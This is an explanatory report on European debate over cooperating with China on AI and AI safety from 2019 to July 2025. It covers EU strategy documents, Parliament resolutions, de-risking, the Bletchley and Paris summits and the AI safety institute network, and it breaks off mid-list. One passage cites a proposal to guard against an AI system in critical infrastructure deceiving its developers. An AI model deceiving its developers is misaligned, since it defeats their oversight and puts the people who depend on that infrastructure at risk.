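# How European debate on AI cooperation with China shifted from 2019 to 2025

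## 2019 to 2022: partner, competitor and rival, and where AI fitted

Since March 2019 the European Union (EU) has officially described China as a partner, an economic competitor and a systemic rival, all at once. The EU uses "systemic rival" to mean a power that promotes alternative models of governance. EU officials meant the description to cover the whole relationship, from climate policy to human rights, and did not specify which label applied to which subject. Artificial intelligence (AI) was a minor part of the discussion at first, but Europeans have since argued over which label fits China on AI, and above all on AI safety.

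AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems through accident, misuse or loss of human control. The worst of these harms, often called extreme AI risks, include AI-aided biological or cyber attacks and even human extinction. Supporters of involving China in this work argue that such harms would cross borders and that China trains some of the world's most capable models. Opponents answer that much of the knowledge involved is dual-use (it has both civilian and military uses) and that the Chinese state already uses AI to watch and censor its citizens. In 2019 few people in European politics were making either argument about AI safety.

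### Who makes China policy in Europe

Several EU bodies shape policy on China. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and negotiates trade agreements. The High Representative runs the EU's diplomatic service. National ministers meet in the Council of the EU and national leaders in the European Council, and on foreign policy they usually need unanimity. The directly elected European Parliament passes laws jointly with the Council and can veto trade agreements. Its foreign policy resolutions are not binding, but they show where a majority of its members (MEPs) stands.

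Member states also have their own China policies, which can differ sharply from the EU's. Italy joined the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, eleven days after the Commission published its 2019 description of China. The European debate also includes the United Kingdom, which left the EU in January 2020 and has since made its own policy on China and AI.

### The Strategic Outlook of March 2019

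*EU-China: A strategic outlook*, issued jointly by the European Commission and the High Representative on 12 March 2019, introduced the description of China as a partner, competitor and rival. It uses four labels. China is a cooperation partner where the two sides want much the same thing, and a negotiating partner where their interests differ and they have to compromise. It is also an economic competitor, because it too seeks "technological leadership", and a systemic rival. Most people later merged the two kinds of partner, which gives the three-part version that politicians still repeat (the 2019 formula).

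The labels apply "simultaneously, in different policy areas", which suggests that the EU can work with China on one danger while opposing it on another. But the Commission also advised the EU to use links between policy areas to gain leverage, which is hard to reconcile with keeping those areas separate. Once subjects are linked, a dispute about human rights can block progress on something unrelated, as happened two years later with an investment agreement.

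The chapter in which the Commission placed each subject, and the action it attached, give a fair idea of how it thought the labels of partner, competitor and rival applied. It did not match subjects to labels in a list, and it called the right balance a political judgement for the European Council.

| Subject | Chapter of the Outlook | Action attached |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Cooperation with China | China to peak its emissions before 2030 |
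| Iran's nuclear programme | Peace and security | Deeper engagement with China |
| AI | European competitiveness | None |
| 5G mobile networks | Security of infrastructure and technology | A common EU approach to 5G security |
| Foreign investment | Security of infrastructure and technology | Member states to screen investments |
| Dual-use exports | Security of infrastructure and technology | None, only a call to adopt new rules quickly |

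The document presents AI, alongside batteries, as an industry in which Europe should pool its efforts. The Commission wanted Europe to become the leading region for "cutting-edge, ethical and secure" AI through more investment, available data, talent and public trust. The AI passage does not mention China, and none of the document's ten actions concerns AI.

The Commission wanted a partnership with China on climate, even though it complained that China was building coal-fired power stations in many countries and so undermining the Paris Agreement. It cited "the sheer size" of Chinese emissions, about 27% of the world total, which meant that nobody could solve the problem without China. One could make the same argument for cooperating on a dangerous technology that China was developing on a large scale, but the Commission did not make it about AI in 2019. It thought of AI as an industry to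 build and a set of products that customers had to trust.

Four weeks later the two sides met in Brussels. In their *EU-China Summit Joint statement* (2019), dated 9 April, the leaders welcomed further exchanges on 5G, including cooperation between companies, and promised closer work against malicious activity in cyberspace through an existing taskforce. The statement's 24 paragraphs also cover marine litter, Antarctic fisheries and a feasibility study on wines and spirits, but they do not mention AI. This is a little surprising, because the Commission's expert group on AI had published its ethics guidelines the day before.

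### The pandemic, the digital dialogue and the sanctions

European attitudes to China worsened during 2020. The pandemic exposed how far European hospitals relied on Chinese medical supplies, and in June the Commission publicly accused China and Russia of running influence operations about the virus. The European Parliament's *Report on a new EU-China strategy* (2021) noted that China nevertheless became the EU's largest partner for trade in goods in 2020, for the first time. Britain also hardened its position. In July 2020 its government ordered telecoms companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese firm Huawei from their 5G networks, and its 2021 foreign policy review called China a systemic competitor, while keeping climate as a subject for cooperation.

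Meanwhile, officials kept talking. On 10 September 2020 Margrethe Vestager, a Commission vice-president, and Liu He, a Chinese vice-premier, held the first High-level Digital Dialogue, a political meeting on digital policy. The agenda included AI, communications standards, research and the safety of products sold online. This was the closest the EU and China came in these years to a direct political channel on AI. They did not hold a second dialogue until September 2023.

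On 30 December 2020 the Commission and China also reached political agreement on the Comprehensive Agreement on Investment. They had been negotiating it since 2013, and the Strategic Outlook had called for it by 2020. The agreement had a realistic chance of taking effect for less than three months. On 22 March 2021 the EU imposed sanctions on four Chinese individuals and one entity over abuses in Xinjiang, where, according to the European Parliament, China has detained more than a million people, most of them Uyghurs and other Muslims. China replied the same day with sanctions on ten Europeans and four entities, including five MEPs, Parliament's human rights subcommittee and the Council committee in which national ambassadors deal with foreign and security policy.

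The investment agreement needed Parliament's consent, and China had just sanctioned Parliament. On 20 May 2021 MEPs voted by 599 to 30, with 58 abstentions, to freeze consideration of the agreement until China lifted the sanctions.

The dispute did not involve AI, but it probably made cooperation on AI harder. China's sanctions list also included two European scholars and the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, one of Europe's main centres of research on the country. Informal exchanges on technical subjects depend on such researchers being able to travel and talk. Parliament argued that the sanctions would further erode trust and hinder bilateral cooperation.

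### Parliament's China resolution of September 2021

Four months after the freeze, on 16 September, Parliament set out what a new China strategy should contain. The European Parliament's press release *Parliament sets out its vision for a new EU strategy on China* gives the vote as 570 to 61, with 40 abstentions. Hilde Vautmans, the Belgian liberal who steered the text through Parliament, said, "We must not be naive when dealing with China." MEPs kept the 2019 formula but now called China a competitor and a systemic rival "in an increasing number of areas".

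They did not give up on cooperation. It came first among the six pillars of their proposed strategy. In the committee text, the European Parliament named these global challenges for dialogue with China:

- human rights
- the environment and climate change
- nuclear disarmament
- economic recovery from COVID-19
- global health crises
- reform of certain multilateral organisations

It also supported cooperation on peace and security, disaster relief, space, and "science, technology and innovation", provided that researchers kept full freedom. AI is on neither list, though the last phrase is broad enough to include it.

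MEPs then warned that some fields of cooperation, such as information and communications technology (ICT) and aerospace, can have dual uses, and that these "can be used against Chinese citizens and the West". Anyone proposing joint work on AI safety would have had to address both risks. A method for making a model follow instructions more reliably could help a censor as well as a hospital, and a finding about how models fail could help an attacker. Parliament named the fields of concern but offered no way to tell safe cooperation from unsafe cooperation within them.

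Where MEPs did write about AI, they saw China as a rival. They wanted more money for AI research, partly to close the technological gap with China. They wanted to develop AI rules with partners that "share the EU's liberal and democratic values", and rejected social scoring, the rating of citizens by their behaviour. Elsewhere they expressed concern about China's "digital authoritarianism" and its efforts to promote its digital governance model abroad.

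The European Parliament's *Een nieuwe EU-strategie ten aanzien van China* (2021), the Dutch version of the adopted text, keeps all of these passages, including the committee's list of global challenges and its wording on dual-use technology and AI. One change in the cooperation paragraphs concerns Afghanistan. The committee had wanted to work with China to support the peace process there. Within weeks of the Taliban taking Kabul in August, MEPs changed the aim of this cooperation to stopping the country from becoming a breeding ground for terrorism.

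The MEPs' paragraph on infectious disease is perhaps more relevant to AI. They asked the EU to talk with China about recognising outbreaks, mapping risks and building early warning systems, and also demanded an independent investigation into the origins of COVID-19. So a large majority accepted narrow, practical cooperation on a catastrophic risk with a government they distrusted on the same subject. But the pandemic had just killed a great many Europeans, and most MEPs had no comparable reason to worry about AI.

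### Parliament's AI resolution of May 2022

In April 2022, a European Parliament special committee that worked only on AI sent its *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* to the full Parliament. The committee argued that many fears about AI rest on "hypothetical concepts" such as superintelligence, and it doubted that such systems were possible. It said existing AI could "only solve clearly defined tasks" in narrow fields. It wanted lawmakers to deal with harms that were already visible, such as racial and sex discrimination by automated systems.

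That judgement looks mistaken now, but it was common in 2022, and it helps to explain why MEPs saw so little to discuss with China. The EU can forbid discrimination and intrusive surveillance on its own territory without Beijing's help. But a country that mainly fears AI getting out of human control has reason to care how other countries build AI, whatever it thinks of their governments.

The committee described China mostly as a competitor and an exporter of bad practice. It said China was promoting AI partnerships to export its surveillance practices, social scoring and censorship strategies. China had signed standards and cooperation agreements with 52 countries through the Belt and Road Initiative, and the committee thought that several of these standards conflicted with human rights. The committee put annual public investment in AI at about €1 billion for the EU, €5.1 billion for the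 United States and up to €6.8 billion for China. It briefly noted that China had introduced rules on recommender systems (the software that chooses what users see online) and an ethics code for AI, but it did not suggest exchanging experience with China on either.

The committee restated the EU's wish for a global agreement on common standards for responsible AI, but said it believed "as a matter of principle" that like-minded democracies should shape the debate together. It listed the United States as a partner for setting global rules, and it wanted Britain, which it called one of the leading EU countries in AI before Brexit, to remain a valued partner. It also supported a "critical and ethics-based dialogue" with countries that have "alternative governance models". China obviously fits that description, although the committee did not name it there. This is the closest either resolution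 comes to endorsing talks with China on AI, and the committee specified no forum, agenda or purpose for the dialogue.

Military AI was a partial exception. The committee warned that poorly controlled AI in command centres or missile launch facilities could escalate an automated conflict, and it called for international negotiations on a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. Such a ban would achieve little without China, so on this subject MEPs accepted the case for dealing with a rival over a shared danger. They still wanted to design the wider framework for AI-assisted weapons with like-minded partners.

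Parliament adopted the resolution on 3 May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. The vote is weak evidence of MEPs' views on China, because only a handful of the resolution's roughly 300 paragraphs concern it, and MEPs were also voting on skills, health data and broadband. But the official summary, the European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*, confirms that the adopted version kept the preference for "like-minded democratic partners". Axel Voss, the German conservative who led the work, was blunter in the debate. He warned that if Europe lost its position, it would resign itself to the status of "digital colonies", according to Science|Business' *Parliament gives EU a push to move faster on artificial intelligence* (2022).

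### Who argued for working with China on AI

Neither the Commission's Strategic Outlook nor Parliament's two resolutions proposed joint work with China on AI safety. The clearest European case for cooperation came from academics and concerned AI ethics and governance more than extreme risks.

In 2020, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, published *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* with three co-authors, including Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The paper argued that misunderstanding, relative to real disagreement about values, does more to undermine trust between East Asia and the West than people usually suppose. It also argued that real disagreement need not prevent cooperation, because countries can work together on some areas of AI without agreeing on all of them, and can sometimes settle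 a practical question while still disagreeing about the principle behind it. It proposed modest steps: translating key documents, exchanging researchers and building joint research agendas.

MEPs' resolutions contain the main objections to this paper, though they were not written in reply to it. MEPs did not think they had misunderstood Xinjiang. On surveillance and social scoring, Parliament disagreed with China about what AI should be used for, and better translation would not have resolved that. The dual-use warning is a separate and arguably harder objection, since it applies even to researchers who agree on everything. The academic case looks stronger on questions where both sides want the same result, such as how to test whether a system will behave reliably. It also resembled the approach of the Strategic Outlook, which labelled China differently depending on the subject.

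European governments were willing to endorse AI principles alongside China in large groups. The G20, which includes China and the EU, endorsed a set of AI principles in June 2019, and UNESCO's member states, also including China, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. Both texts are broad and non-binding, and agreeing to principles in a large group is much easier than setting up a bilateral programme.

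The Left group in the European Parliament dissented from the 2021 China report. In the group's minority position, printed with the report, Idoia Villanueva Ruiz wrote that the EU had no interest in becoming part of the rivalry between China and the United States, and that the EU and China should address global problems jointly. Although these were the MEPs most open to China, their examples were vaccines and economic recovery, not AI.

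### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, twenty days after Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping had declared a friendship without limits. China did not condemn the invasion. For many Europeans, particularly in the east of the EU, this changed the meaning of the word "rival". It had mostly referred to governance and values, but now it also covered the possibility that China would help a country waging war in Europe. EU leaders pressed China on this at a video summit on 1 April, which Josep Borrell, the High Representative, later called a "dialogue of the deaf". In August Estonia and Latvia left China's forum with central and eastern European countries, as Lithuania had in 2021.

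Europeans also learned from the war how expensive it was to depend on Russian gas. When EU leaders debated China in October 2022, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen compared that dependence to Europe's reliance on Chinese technology and raw materials, an idea that became the policy of de-risking the following year. The experience strengthened the case for strategic autonomy, meaning Europe's ability to act on its own interests without depending on another power. It also made any new technology project with China harder to defend, although none of this was about AI safety.

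The leaders kept the 2019 formula, and some continued to test whether China could be a partner. German Chancellor Olaf Scholz flew to Beijing with company executives in November 2022, drawing criticism at home and in other capitals. Xi joined him in opposing the use or threat of nuclear weapons, and Scholz said afterwards that this alone had made the trip worthwhile. The EU had no such exchange with China on the dangers of AI, and their digital dialogue had by then not met for more than two years.

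## 2023 and 2024: de-risking and talks on AI risks at the same time

In 2023 von der Leyen turned her warning about dependence on China into a policy she called de-risking. It means reducing dangerous dependence and the leakage of sensitive technology to China, without cutting economic ties. The Commission soon put AI on its list of sensitive technologies. In the same months it began asking China to discuss the extreme risks of AI, a subject EU institutions had hardly raised before.

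### What de-risking asked of member states

In *Speech by President von der Leyen on EU-China relations*, given a week before she visited Beijing, von der Leyen (2023) said it was neither viable nor in Europe's interest to "decouple" from China. She wanted "de-risking through diplomacy", meaning frank and regular talks, alongside economic de-risking. The economic measures were to make European industry more competitive, use existing trade tools more boldly, create new tools for sensitive technologies, and work with partners. She named AI among these technologies, along with microelectronics, quantum computing, robotics and biotech. Where a technology might have military uses or affect human rights, she wanted "a clear line" on which exports and investments were in Europe's security interests.

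She also listed subjects on which diplomacy with China could still work, including climate, biodiversity, pandemic preparedness and nuclear non-proliferation, but she did not include AI. Table.Media's *Von der Leyen shows clear lines toward Beijing* (2023) noted that she never used the familiar "partner, competitor, rival" formula, though she spoke of keeping European knowledge from "those who are also systemic rivals".

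In her speech, which did not bind member states, von der Leyen mostly asked them for unity, but she got little. French President Emmanuel Macron, who joined her in Beijing in April, told reporters on the way home that Europe should not get caught up in crises that were not its own, such as one over Taiwan. He was arguing for strategic autonomy from the United States as much as from China.

The policy took formal shape on 20 June in the European Commission's *European Economic Security Strategy* (2023), written jointly with the High Representative. The text never names China. It refers instead to "destinations of concern that operate civil-military fusion strategies", which describes China's policy of sharing technology between its civilian sector and its armed forces. The Commission again grouped AI with quantum technology and advanced semiconductors, as dual-use technologies whose leakage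 could strengthen another country's military or intelligence services. It asked member states to:

- assess the risks of the most sensitive technologies together with the Commission by the end of 2023
- set up national screening of foreign investment, if they had not done so
- apply the agreed restrictions on high-risk suppliers of 5G equipment
- send experts to a new group on the risks of European investment abroad

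Export controls were harder because national governments mainly decide on them. The Commission promised a proposal by the end of the year, and an initiative on outbound investment. Agence Europe's *European Commission lays foundations for discussions on strengthening EU's economic security* reported that opinion was divided on both, and that the Commission's main aim at this stage was to start a debate. In January 2024, the Commission published a white paper on each, inviting further discussion.

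The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on critical technology areas for the EU's economic security* (3 October 2023) lists ten areas and selects four to assess first: advanced semiconductors, AI, quantum technologies and biotechnologies. The criteria were a technology's power to transform other sectors, the risk of civil and military fusion, and the risk of misuse to violate human rights. According to the Commission's *Commission recommends carrying out risk assessments on four critical technology areas* (2023), the AI category includes computer vision, language processing and object recognition.

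The recommendation was not binding on member states. The assessments were not to single out any country, and the Commission insisted that it was too early to conclude which measures, if any, would follow. None of the three texts therefore required a European university or company to end a project with China. They also dealt only with the danger that others would obtain European technology and misuse it. They did not cover the risk that an AI system built in China or Europe might cause a disaster by accident.

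### How much research Europe and China shared

In November 2023 the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a Berlin institute that China had sanctioned in 2021, published *AI entanglements*, a study of the research ties that de-risking would address. The study, supported by the German Foreign Office, covered 36,951 English-language papers on AI from 2017 to 2022. Each had at least one author with an affiliation in China and one with an affiliation in Europe. Such papers rose from about 5% of Europe's AI output in 2017 to about 10% in 2021. Their share of China's English-language AI output grew more slowly, from 6% to 8%.

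British institutions took part in roughly 47% of the joint papers in MERICS's count, which defined Europe as the EU, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. By 2021, about a fifth of all British AI papers had a Chinese co-author. About half of the joint papers disclosed their funding, and 80% of those had funding from China.

The most relevant finding for de-risking is that 16,386 papers, or 44% of the total, had a co-author from a Chinese institution that the military controls or has close ties with. These institutions include the National University of Defense Technology and the "Seven Sons of National Defense", nominally civilian universities that supply China's defence industry with research and staff. Some of the joint work is troubling. In 2022 a researcher at the German armed forces' university in Munich co-authored a study with colleagues at a Chinese military university on using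 machine learning to extract data from remote sensing images, a capability that automated targeting requires. In 2021 a researcher affiliated with the University of Huddersfield worked on detecting "abnormalities" of behaviour in surveillance video with a university that runs joint laboratories with China's Ministry of Public Security.

But an author's affiliation does not make a paper military. MERICS found many joint papers on medical or environmental uses of AI with universities that also do defence research. Judging the 44% figure properly also requires knowing what share of all Chinese AI research comes from these institutions. Several are large engineering universities, so European researchers might meet their staff often without seeking them out. The count could also miss risks, since MERICS's risk assessment left out Tsinghua University, which does important military AI research and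 trains students from the armed forces.

The growth in joint papers shows that European and Chinese scientists worked together a great deal, but the figures don't measure cooperation on AI safety. The papers cover AI in general, with computer vision a prominent topic, and MERICS did not count safety research separately. It did mention that Siemens, which has an AI laboratory in Beijing, works on "ethical, safe, and responsible AI" with Chinese partners.

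MERICS, which China had sanctioned in 2021, recommended managing AI research ties with China more carefully and keeping most of them. It said governments should help universities check their partners, consider export controls on some specialised software and trained models, and consider refusing students linked to China's military or security ministries clearance to study certain AI subjects. It thought a general break would deprive Europe of access to a leading research country and of chances to "ensure the safe development and deployment of AI".

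### Jourová takes extreme risks to Beijing

Von der Leyen's trip in April 2023 also revived the High-level Digital Dialogue. When it met in September, the Commission had something new to say about AI. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and in May 2023 more than 350 researchers, engineers and executives, some of them Chinese, had signed a one-sentence statement calling for action against the risk of extinction from AI.

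On 13 September von der Leyen quoted that warning in her State of the Union speech to Parliament. She called for a global panel of scientists, technology companies and independent experts on AI, similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments (ANSA, 2023). In the same speech she announced an investigation into Chinese subsidies for electric cars. Only sixteen months earlier, Parliament had adopted a resolution based on a committee report that dismissed superintelligence as hypothetical.

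Věra Jourová, the Commission vice-president who had recently taken over Vestager's digital duties, brought the proposal to Beijing. The South China Morning Post's *In whirlwind China trip, EU digital boss will pitch AI global governing* reported that EU officials wanted to discuss hazards that AI developers had themselves flagged, from biological and cyber risks to extinction, and that they expected more disagreement than agreement overall. Her programme included a visit to an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua, the university whose military research MERICS would describe two months later. Europeans who want to talk to Chinese experts on AI safety will often find them at such universities, which makes a simple ban on working with risky institutions awkward.

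Jourová met Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing on 18 September. According to ANSA, she argued that "the extreme risks posed by the exponential growth of AI" required effective global governance, and that China's importance made dialogue necessary even though the EU and Chinese approaches were far apart. She also raised the UN's findings on the use of AI against human rights in Xinjiang. The two sides agreed to contribute to work on AI governance that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had begun.

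The European Commission's press release from that day does not mention extreme risks. According to the release, the Commission presented its draft AI Act, called for ethical use of AI with full respect for human rights, complained about China's rules on industrial data, and explained de-risking to its hosts. The concrete results were an action plan on unsafe products sold online and the revival of a technical dialogue on digital policy. Jourová evidently did raise extreme risks, but the talks produced no bilateral commitment on them. Fifteen days later she helped launch the risk assessments on AI and said the EU wanted to be "a player, and not a playground" in geopolitical competition over technology.

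The idea of a scientific panel survived, and in September 2024 UN member states, including China, agreed to set one up for AI. The EU and China had promised to contribute at the UN, but the Beijing talks led to no separate EU-China programme on AI safety.

### The dispute over inviting China to Bletchley

The day after Jourová's meeting, Britain confirmed that it had invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The timing was difficult for Prime Minister Rishi Sunak because news had just broken that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China, and some Conservative MPs wanted the government to formally classify China as a threat. The researcher denied the allegation, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

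Former prime minister Liz Truss asked Sunak to withdraw the invitation. In her letter, which The Independent quoted, she wrote that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". She added that no reasonable person expected China to abide by anything agreed at such a summit. She also thought the reasoning behind Britain's ban on Huawei in 5G networks should have applied to the invitation.

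Foreign Secretary James Cleverly replied that Britain could not keep its public safe from the risks of AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations", HuffPost UK reported. Sunak similarly said there could be no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) saw this as somewhat consistent with Britain's foreign policy, which called China an "epoch-defining" challenge while leaving room for constructive relations. It also warned that China might still pull out because Washington had tightened export controls on AI chips in October. The day after Washington's decision, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that opposed such barriers.

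Outside government, some specialists made a more tactical case for inviting China. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* collected views from experts convened by GovAI, a British research organisation. Several said that China was likely to be shut out of other important forums, such as the G7, and would be more inclined to reject rules that Western states had begun writing without it. One disagreed that China should be invited.

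China attended the summit and signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the EU. The signatories promised a shared approach to identifying and reducing AI risks. Sunak said that both those who opposed the invitation and those who thought agreement impossible had been wrong. He had a point, but the declaration did not really test Truss's objection about compliance, because it imposed no specific duties that China could have broken.

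The summit's second day covered more practical matters. Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden had said that some sessions were for like-minded countries and might not be appropriate for China. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reported that Vice-Minister Wu Zhaohui attended the senior meeting that day, but Britain did not list him among the participants and he was not in the group photograph. China did not back the meeting's agreement on testing AI models, and its ministry declined to say why. The EU backed the agreement, so the group it belonged to on testing was already smaller than the one it belonged to on principles.

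Some Chinese participants wanted the summit to go further. Yi Zeng, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on cross-cultural cooperation, chaired a session on unpredictable advances in AI. In closing remarks reported in ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, he proposed that every country have something like an AI safety institute and that these institutes form a network. Wu asked for a greater voice for developing countries and for open-source access to AI, though Zeng's group had worried that such access could be dangerous. Scientists had found it easier to agree. In October, at Ditchley Park near Oxford, prominent researchers from China and the West had called for coordinated global action on AI safety research, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

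In Brussels, Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two MEPs leading Parliament's work on the AI Act, accepted that dialogue with China was inevitable but told Euronews that democracies first had to align with each other as closely as they could (Pitchers, *Can the EU and its allies cooperate with China on AI safety*). Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS was optimistic about exchanges between companies and engineers but much less so about those between governments, because China used bodies such as the UN to legitimise an approach to AI that put state security above individual rights. Tudorache's order of priorities resembles the one Parliament had adopted in 2022, but he now named China and said the reason to talk to it was to address the larger risks.

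### The December 2023 summit

EU and Chinese leaders met in Beijing on 7 December. Afterwards, von der Leyen said in *Statement by President von der Leyen at the joint press conference* that although their governance models differed, the two sides had agreed to seek cooperation on AI "at the global level". This went further than anything the two sides had said about AI at their 2019 summit, but it was vague, and the wording pointed to the UN and similar forums.

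The EU and China framed AI differently in their official accounts of the 2023 summit. IEU Monitoring's *24th EU-China Summit* (2023) reproduces both the EU press release and the Chinese readout. In the EU text, AI appears in a paragraph on the digital economy, where the EU asks for "a level playing field" for AI that respects human rights and fundamental freedoms. In the Chinese text, Xi proposes dialogue and cooperation on AI as one of the "major issues concerning the future of humanity". According to the Chinese text, the EU side also wanted to cooperate on such issues, "such as climate change and AI".

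Each side published the version that suited it. Xi had complained at the meeting that Europe should not treat China as a rival just because their systems differed, and a shared danger to humanity supported that argument. The EU was negotiating over a trade deficit of almost €400 billion and wanted fair treatment for its AI companies. But von der Leyen had also raised AI cooperation herself, telling Xi at the start that they would discuss "how to increase our cooperation on global rules for artificial intelligence". The EU press release gave the idea less prominence than she did.

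### 2024: declarations with China, testing without it

France went further than the EU as a whole in engaging China on AI. On 6 May 2024, during Xi's state visit to Paris, the two governments issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance. It acknowledged the risks of AI as well as its benefits, supported international governance with a central role for the UN, and looked ahead to the AI summit that France was to host in February 2025. It did not create a joint programme for testing dangerous models. Von der Leyen joined Macron and Xi in Paris the same day, and her public remarks focused on subsidised electric cars and steel. France was still willing to confront China on trade, and in October it voted for EU duties on Chinese electric cars, while Germany voted against.

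Later that month British Foreign Secretary David Lammy visited China, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, urged him to raise AI safety. Singer's *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (2024) argued that neither government wants terrorists to build a biological weapon with AI or a system in critical infrastructure to deceive its developers. He recommended three measures from a joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists: emergency preparedness agreements, a framework to stop the development of models that cross certain risk levels, and independent research on verifying safety claims. He thought these measures were unlikely to improve China's military capabilities. He was less sure about some other safety work, and wanted Britain to vet technical exchanges in case they helped China build stronger AI. His proposal is a more practical response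 to the dual-use problem than Parliament's general warning in 2021, though officials would still have to decide the hard cases.

Another proposal was for Europe and China to share some technical standards, the specifications that engineers use to build and test products. Standards matter under the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, because a company that follows the EU's "harmonised standards" is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. John Seaman of the French institute Ifri argued for common standards in a policy brief summarised in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI and Technical Standardization in China and the EU*. He thought rivalry over AI was probably unavoidable, but that without some common standards Europe and China would lack the technical basis for cooperating on safety and could drift into decoupling. He wanted the work done in established bodies such as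 ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations, with clear rules on foreign participation and protection against "malign influence".

Standards are an attractive area for cooperation because two governments can agree on how to measure a system's reliability without agreeing on what the system is for. But standards also cover security and ethics, where the governments' disagreement over surveillance matters again. In its economic security strategy, the Commission treated standards partly as a means of influence and sought international standards that reflected European values and interests. Seaman's proposal would have to be pursued alongside that aim, and he himself gave priority to closer work with the United States.

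Governments meanwhile organised the testing of advanced models without China. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States had announced AI safety institutes, public bodies that test such models and study their risks. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their efforts. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for the most capable models, represented the EU.

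The network was close to the one Zeng had asked for at Bletchley, except that it excluded his own country, China. There were practical reasons for this, since China had no single institute equivalent to Britain's, and members might share methods for testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. But the network's first joint test used a model that the American company Meta had already released for anyone to download. It covered general academic knowledge, answers in several languages, and whether the model invented facts, so China would probably not have learned any military secrets by taking part.

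## January to July 2025: American tariffs and the renewed case for engaging China

In November 2024 the United States hosted a meeting of the network of AI safety institutes, without China. Two months later Donald Trump returned to the White House and, on his first day, revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), signed on 23 January, then promised to remove "barriers to American leadership" in AI. The United States was losing interest in shared AI rules, which was a problem for European politicians who wanted democracies to agree on such rules before talking to China, because it was the most important of those democracies.

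Relations with Washington were already tense when Ursula von der Leyen told EU diplomats on 4 February 2025 that there was "room to engage constructively with China" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the EU Ambassadors Conference 2025*). She promised to continue de-risking but thought new agreements could even expand trade and investment. The South China Morning Post noted that this was the second such overture in a fortnight from a politician widely seen as Europe's leading China hawk. She mentioned AI twice, once as something people fear and once as a technology race, but proposed no talks with China about it.

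### The Paris AI summit

On 10 and 11 February, France and India chaired a summit in Paris, the third in the series of AI summits that had begun at Bletchley. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) called for AI to be open, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy. According to China Daily (2025), 58 countries, including China, signed it, along with the EU and the African Union. The United States and Britain did not sign.

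The EU and China again endorsed the same principles, this time without the United States. The text was voluntary and did not commit anyone to testing dangerous models. RTHK (2025) reported that Zhang Guoqing, the vice-premier who had received Jourová in 2023, also offered to work with other countries on keeping AI secure and to share its benefits. The offer was not specific to Europe.

US Vice-President JD Vance spoke about the opportunities AI offered rather than AI safety, the theme of the Bletchley summit, according to the transcript, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He told Europeans that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry. According to Fortune (2025), the speech underscored a three-way rift between the United States, Europe and China.

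Vance then warned against partnering with authoritarian regimes on technology, which he said "never pays off in the long-term". His examples were surveillance cameras and 5G equipment. The Standard's *Vance puts Europe China on notice over AI regulation* called this a thinly veiled shot at China, and quoted his claim that such partnerships meant "chaining your nation" to an authoritarian master. Liz Truss had used the 5G comparison in 2023 to argue against inviting China to Bletchley. The comparison is a strong argument against buying Chinese equipment for a sensitive network, since the supplier may keep access to it for years. It is a weaker argument against joint research on testing AI models, which need not give either side access to the other's systems.

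Britain's refusal to sign had little to do with China. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's spokesman said Britain only signed initiatives it judged to be in its national interest, and the government complained that the text was vague about global governance and weak on national security.

### Ukraine, tariffs and the national capitals

Days after the Paris summit, American officials opened talks with Russia about ending the war in Ukraine, without Ukraine or the EU. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, saw an opportunity and used the Munich Security Conference to call for Europe to take part in the negotiations and to propose a wider rethink of relations between China and Europe. But Chatham House's *Trump is pushing Europe and China closer together. Europe should tread carefully* (2025) pointed out that he endorsed the bilateral American-Russian talks a few days later.

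On 2 April Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, including 20% on EU goods. A week later he suspended the higher rates for ninety days, leaving 10% in place, and the EU paused its own countermeasures. China retaliated by requiring export licences from 4 April for seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Diplomacy In An Age of Disruption* (2025). The requirement applied to exports to every country, so the dispute between the US and China also hurt European manufacturers.

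China also made friendlier gestures. In spring it lifted the sanctions it had imposed on MEPs in 2021. Parliament had already removed its own guidelines restricting members' contact with Chinese counterparts in February. The governments of the larger European countries did not respond to China in the same way:

- **Spain** was the most receptive. Foreign Minister José Manuel Albares said he was willing to take up Wang's offer, and Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez visited China in April while his government pursued Chinese investment. The documented exchanges mostly concern trade.
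- **France** wanted to avoid a trade war. Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot spoke in China of "a strong Sino-French partnership" on global crises, but insisted that Europe would not compromise its interests, according to The Diplomat's *Between China's Advance and America's Retreat*.
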